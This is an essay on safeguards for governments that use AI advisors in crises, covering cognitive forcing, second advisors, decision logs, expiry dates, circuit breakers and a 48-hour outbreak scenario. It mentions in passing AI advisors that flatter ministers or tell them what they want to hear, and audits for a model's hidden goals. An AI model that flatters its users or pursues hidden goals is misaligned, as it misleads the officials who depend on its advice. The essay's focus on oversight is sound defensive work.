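Ministers who write down their own answers before seeing the AI advisor's can't unknowingly borrow from it. Researchers call this step a cognitive forcing function, one that makes people think when they might otherwise just accept a suggestion. Keeping the ministers' answers hidden from the advisor also prevents it from flattering what they wrote.

In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a replacement. Most got advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button. When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had to do one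 of these things first.

People with no AI still did better on those questions, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% with forcing and 8% with immediate advice. Forcing therefore undid less than half of the harm. Across all questions, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), presumably because people who resisted bad advice also resisted some good advice. The three forcing methods didn't differ significantly from one another.

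Professionals face the same trade-off. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer took no longer and agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. But they changed only 5% of their diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, although it was 94% accurate and they were about 90% accurate. These figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the conflicts, so committing to an answer first kept the radiologists from correcting their own mistakes, even as it protected them from some of the AI's.

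Some cognitive forcing methods have failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such methods did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that training in forcing strategies reduced diagnostic errors among mental health professionals in one trial but not among medical students in another. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often find the most effective methods frustrating, and busy ministers may therefore soon abandon them.

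Much of this research also gives participants too little information to justify claims that their decisions were biased. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, found that only 10 of 39 studies claiming to show biased decisions had given enough. For example, someone who doesn't know how often an AI is right can't work out how much to rely on it.

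Five minutes of writing still seems worthwhile for a cabinet, because it barely delays the decision and helps most when the advice is wrong. "We don't know" should also be an acceptable answer, since AI advice makes people less willing to give it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports that when accuracy earned no reward, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Some must therefore have abandoned correct answers of their own.

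The written judgements are also useful after the decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measured reliance on AI by having people make a prediction, see advice from one or more AI systems, and then predict again. A cabinet that kept ministers' judgements from before and after they saw the AI's advice could learn within a year or so how much the advice changes those judgements, and sometimes whether it improves them.

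### Explanations and lists of options

Asking the advisor to explain its advice has had mostly disappointing results. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such research, lists two common kinds of explanation as having no effect on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Showing people how uncertain the AI was had no effect either.

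In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an explanation and a more detailed breakdown made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. They followed right advice or rejected wrong advice in 66.9% of cases, compared with 61.8% when they saw only a recommendation, but following the AI more often raises this figure when the AI is usually right. About two thirds of the recommendations they overrode were correct.

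Looking at the evidence may be more useful than reading an argument about it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to look at the evidence in the first place. But it gives ministers some reason to ask for the hospital reports rather than a longer defence of the ranking.

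An advisor could also offer several options instead of one recommendation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with 228 American critical care physicians, using difficult cases in which the AI's advice was often poor. Physicians chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time unaided, 56.3% with a single recommendation, 47.9% with a list of options to consider and 42.9% with a list of options to avoid. No form of advice produced results significantly different from those of unaided physicians, but physicians did significantly better with the single recommendation than with the list of options to avoid. If they had always followed the single recommendation, they would have chosen the best treatment only 31.8% of the time. They seem to have improved on bad recommendations by choosing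 a similar but better treatment.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reported a different result. In its experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. They chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when a biased AI recommended what to do, but their decisions stayed unbiased when it only attached a descriptive flag to the case. These participants were already unbiased without AI, so they did better with weaker advice. The physicians in the earlier study struggled on their own and may have needed a definite proposal to react to. A cabinet facing an unfamiliar disease is probably more like those physicians.

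### The case against, and a second advisor

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent experiment on groups. In 138 groups of three, members chose among three job candidates in a text chat. Each member had private information that pointed to a different candidate, so they could identify the best one only by sharing what they knew. In two thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator that didn't know the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without the facilitator.

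Part of this gain may come from more agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the groups with AI were much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate. The researchers also didn't test the three kinds of help separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from arguing the other side. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior group members felt less isolated when an AI argued against the majority, but they described its effect on the outcome as subtle, and some doubted it was worth the effort.

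A cabinet could ask its advisor for the best case against suspending flights and have one minister present it. This is most useful if the minister also asks what the briefing left out, which in the example would be the poultry plant.

A second advisor from another developer can expose a slant specific to one company's model, although shared errors limit its value. It may also reduce the weight ministers give their own judgement. In an experiment with 69 people, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that participants who heard from two AI sources gave only about a third of the weight to their own first estimate. At that weighting, a minister who starts at 400 infected travellers and hears 900 from both advisors would end up at about 730. If both advisors used the same hospital reports, two thirds of the weight would rest on one source. The second advisor should therefore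 use separate data where possible and should never see the first one's answer.

### Preparing before a crisis

An audit for hidden goals takes weeks, so it has to be done before a crisis. Auditors are more likely to find such a goal if they can inspect the model's internals and training data, so a government needs to negotiate that access when it buys the system. The auditors should be independent of both the developer and the office that uses the advice, since either might prefer not to find a problem.

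An audit is of little use once the developer replaces the audited model. Using a fixed version solves this, but if auditors need three months to test each new version and models improve quickly, the government could lose a lot by waiting. No study seems to have measured whether audits or fixed versions improve a government's decisions, so the argument for them is that they would make failures easier to find.

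Practice without AI is meant to preserve the skills officials need when the advisor is wrong or unavailable. The closest evidence comes from aviation. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their manual control of the aircraft was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. This suggests a ministry's drills should include working out what the hospital reports mean, as well as finding the phone numbers. Nobody has tested how often officials need to practise, though one afternoon a month might be enough.

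### Names and expiry dates

A useful log records what the advisor recommended, which model version and data it used, what ministers thought beforehand, and who made the decision. Filling it in takes a few minutes and makes it possible to trace a mistake later. Naming the person who decided may also improve the decision. In a laboratory study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. If the person named lacks the time or authority to reject the recommendation, the log will only identify a scapegoat.

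A measure with an expiry date ends unless somebody can justify keeping it, so correcting a mistake doesn't depend on somebody noticing it and persuading the government to act.

Governments can defeat expiry dates by renewing measures out of habit. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act about a week after the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, then kept renewing or re-enacting it until permanent legislation replaced it in 2000. In 2006 the US Congress made permanent 14 of 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act that were due to expire. Those powers may have deserved to continue, but an expiry date doesn't guarantee a fresh decision. It works better if the government has to publish evidence that the measure is working before any vote to renew it.

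### Why a pause of five seconds helped

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, then quickly recovered and ended the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). One large investor's program had been selling E-minis, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that it sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, even though the program kept selling until 2:51.

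The report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC (2010), explains that a pause gives traders time to reconsider their strategies and gives algorithms time to reset. Automated traders had been reacting to price changes that other automated traders caused. A pause stops this loop and gives people who think prices are too low a chance to buy. The pause didn't cover individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a penny.

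The SEC soon approved a wider safeguard, known as a circuit breaker. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), a share whose price moved 10% within five minutes would stop trading for five minutes on every US market. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought a five-second pause had worked well on the day of the flash crash but might be too short after major news.

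A different circuit breaker, which stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes after a 7% fall, operated four times in March 2020 as COVID-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Most of the group's members came from the exchanges, which run the system. On 16 March the halt came one second after trading opened, and the market still ended the day down 12%, because a pause doesn't change the bad news investors are reacting to. The academic paper *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most.

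Pauses can also backfire. China suspended its circuit breakers in 2016 after four days. BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* describes the "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt begins. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found no sign of this in March 2020. Border closures could still cause a similar rush. If a cabinet announces a flight suspension two days ahead, travellers may fill the planes before it begins.

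### Pausing when a rival may not

Market halts work partly because they stop everyone at once. No regulator can make rival governments pause together, so a country that pauses alone may give its opponent an advantage.

Suppose a government receives a report that a rival is about to seize an island, and the report has a 30% chance of being true. Sending troops needlessly would do 10 units of harm, so the expected harm of acting at once is 7. The government could instead spend six hours checking the report. If the report is true and the rival keeps advancing, the delay will do 40 units of harm. The expected harm of checking is then 12, so the government should act at once. If the two countries have agreed to halt troop movements while they talk, the delay might do only 10 units of harm. The expected harm of checking would then be 3, making it the better choice.

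The AI advisor is equally accurate in both cases, but they differ in how much a government could lose by waiting. Governments can reduce that potential loss in advance through such agreements, provided each can verify that the other has stopped. A government can also reduce it alone, for example by stationing enough defenders on the island to hold it for a day.

### A cabinet with 48 hours

An outbreak keeps spreading while a cabinet checks the advice, so the cabinet may need a temporary measure in the meantime. Suppose it has 48 hours to respond to unexplained pneumonia abroad. It can begin by sorting its options by how easily it could undo them.

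| Option | How easily the cabinet can undo it | Checking it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Test arriving passengers | Within hours, at little cost | Health minister approves and logs it |
| Suspend flights for 72 hours | Within a day, though the lost income (up to $6 million) is gone | Written judgements, calls to hospitals, the case against, a cabinet vote |
| Leave flights running | Not at all, if infected people land and spread the virus | The same as for suspension |
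| Buy $200 million of antiviral drugs | Partly, if the contract allows cancellation | All of the above, a second advisor and a financial review |
| Publicly accuse the foreign government of hiding an outbreak | Hardly at all | Laboratory results, evidence from a separate source and a full cabinet discussion |

If the advisor proposed only three options, staff should add any that it missed, and they should always include doing nothing.

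In the first hour, ministers write down how likely they think person-to-person spread is, and the health minister orders testing at airports. Over the next several hours, staff phone the hospitals to ask what the patients have in common. They give a second advisor the original reports rather than the first advisor's summary, and ask both advisors for the case against suspension. By hour 12 the cabinet votes on a 72-hour suspension, to start immediately. It has another 36 hours to decide on the drugs and wait for laboratory results.

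When it votes, the cabinet also records what would make it change course. It might lift the suspension early if the laboratory finds a bird virus, every patient had contact with poultry, and none of 60 close contacts tests positive. If the virus infected one close contact in 20, there would be only about a 5% chance that all 60 tested negative. Infected contacts can test negative at first, so the tests need to be repeated a few days later.

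The cabinet might extend the suspension if someone with no link to poultry has a confirmed infection. A single positive test shouldn't be enough, because if 1% of uninfected people test positive, testing 60 of them will produce at least one false positive about 45% of the time. One named official compares the latest results with these conditions every morning. The suspension ends after 72 hours unless the cabinet extends it.

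Setting the conditions beforehand matters because ministers who have defended a suspension will be tempted to read any result as support for it. An AI advisor that tends to tell them what they want to hear could help them do so.

### With two hours left

If the cabinet has only two hours, the laboratory results won't arrive in time, so it should postpone the accusation and the drug purchase, unless delay would mean losing the drugs altogether. It should still keep the five minutes of writing, a 20-minute call to the hospitals, ten minutes for the case against, and the log. It should consult a second advisor only if staff have already set one up.

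The cabinet also shortens the measure to 24 hours, which costs about $2 million. If there is a 10% chance that the illness spreads between people, and another day of arrivals would then cost the country $50 million, the suspension saves $5 million on average, more than it costs. At a 3% chance it saves only $1.5 million, so testing alone would be better. The cabinet then uses the next day for the checks it skipped. It should commit to those checks when it votes, or it may extend an unchecked measure one day at a time for weeks.

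### What to do first

People who favour safeguards disagree about priorities. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build and test better advisors early, and Forethought's draft guidance for advisors has a similar aim. If an advisor raises missing options unprompted, a minister doesn't have to remember to ask for them. But a better advisor doesn't ensure officials use it well.

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that the US government should adopt AI sooner. Agencies that start early have time to hire experts, test systems and add safeguards, steps they might skimp on if they had to automate in a hurry during a crisis. The paper reports that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones, and that the Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. In case adoption comes late anyway, it suggests preparing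 emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government. Those teams would still need security clearances and working contracts, which are hard to arrange in a crisis.

The paper warns that speed has dangers: whoever controls the systems could influence the government, rival countries might speed up their own adoption, and steady use could make officials less alert to the risks. The last is the most serious for a cabinet, because trust built on routine questions can mislead officials in a novel crisis. Early adoption seems most useful for tasks such as forecasting hospital admissions, where officials soon find out whether the advice was right.

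Governments can also prepare without depending on AI. In July 2026 the British government published five scenarios of how AI might develop so that officials could test their policies against them (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*).

Others want to keep certain decisions slow or under human control, however good AI advisors become. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. For a decision like that, even a small chance of catching a mistake can justify a long delay. But requiring a human to decide achieves little if that person has four minutes and no information except what the AI provides, so the rule would also need to guarantee time and independent evidence. If the rule covered too many decisions, it would bring back the delays that led to deaths in the early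 weeks of COVID-19.

Much of the dispute depends on when the urgent decisions will arrive. If an intelligence explosion is ten years away, governments lose little by testing advisors thoroughly before adopting them. If it is two years away, governments that wait may face it with no experience of using AI advice. A ministry with five AI specialists can't assign all of them to auditing models, training officials and running drills at once. I would start with the audits, because the training depends on knowing where the advisor fails.
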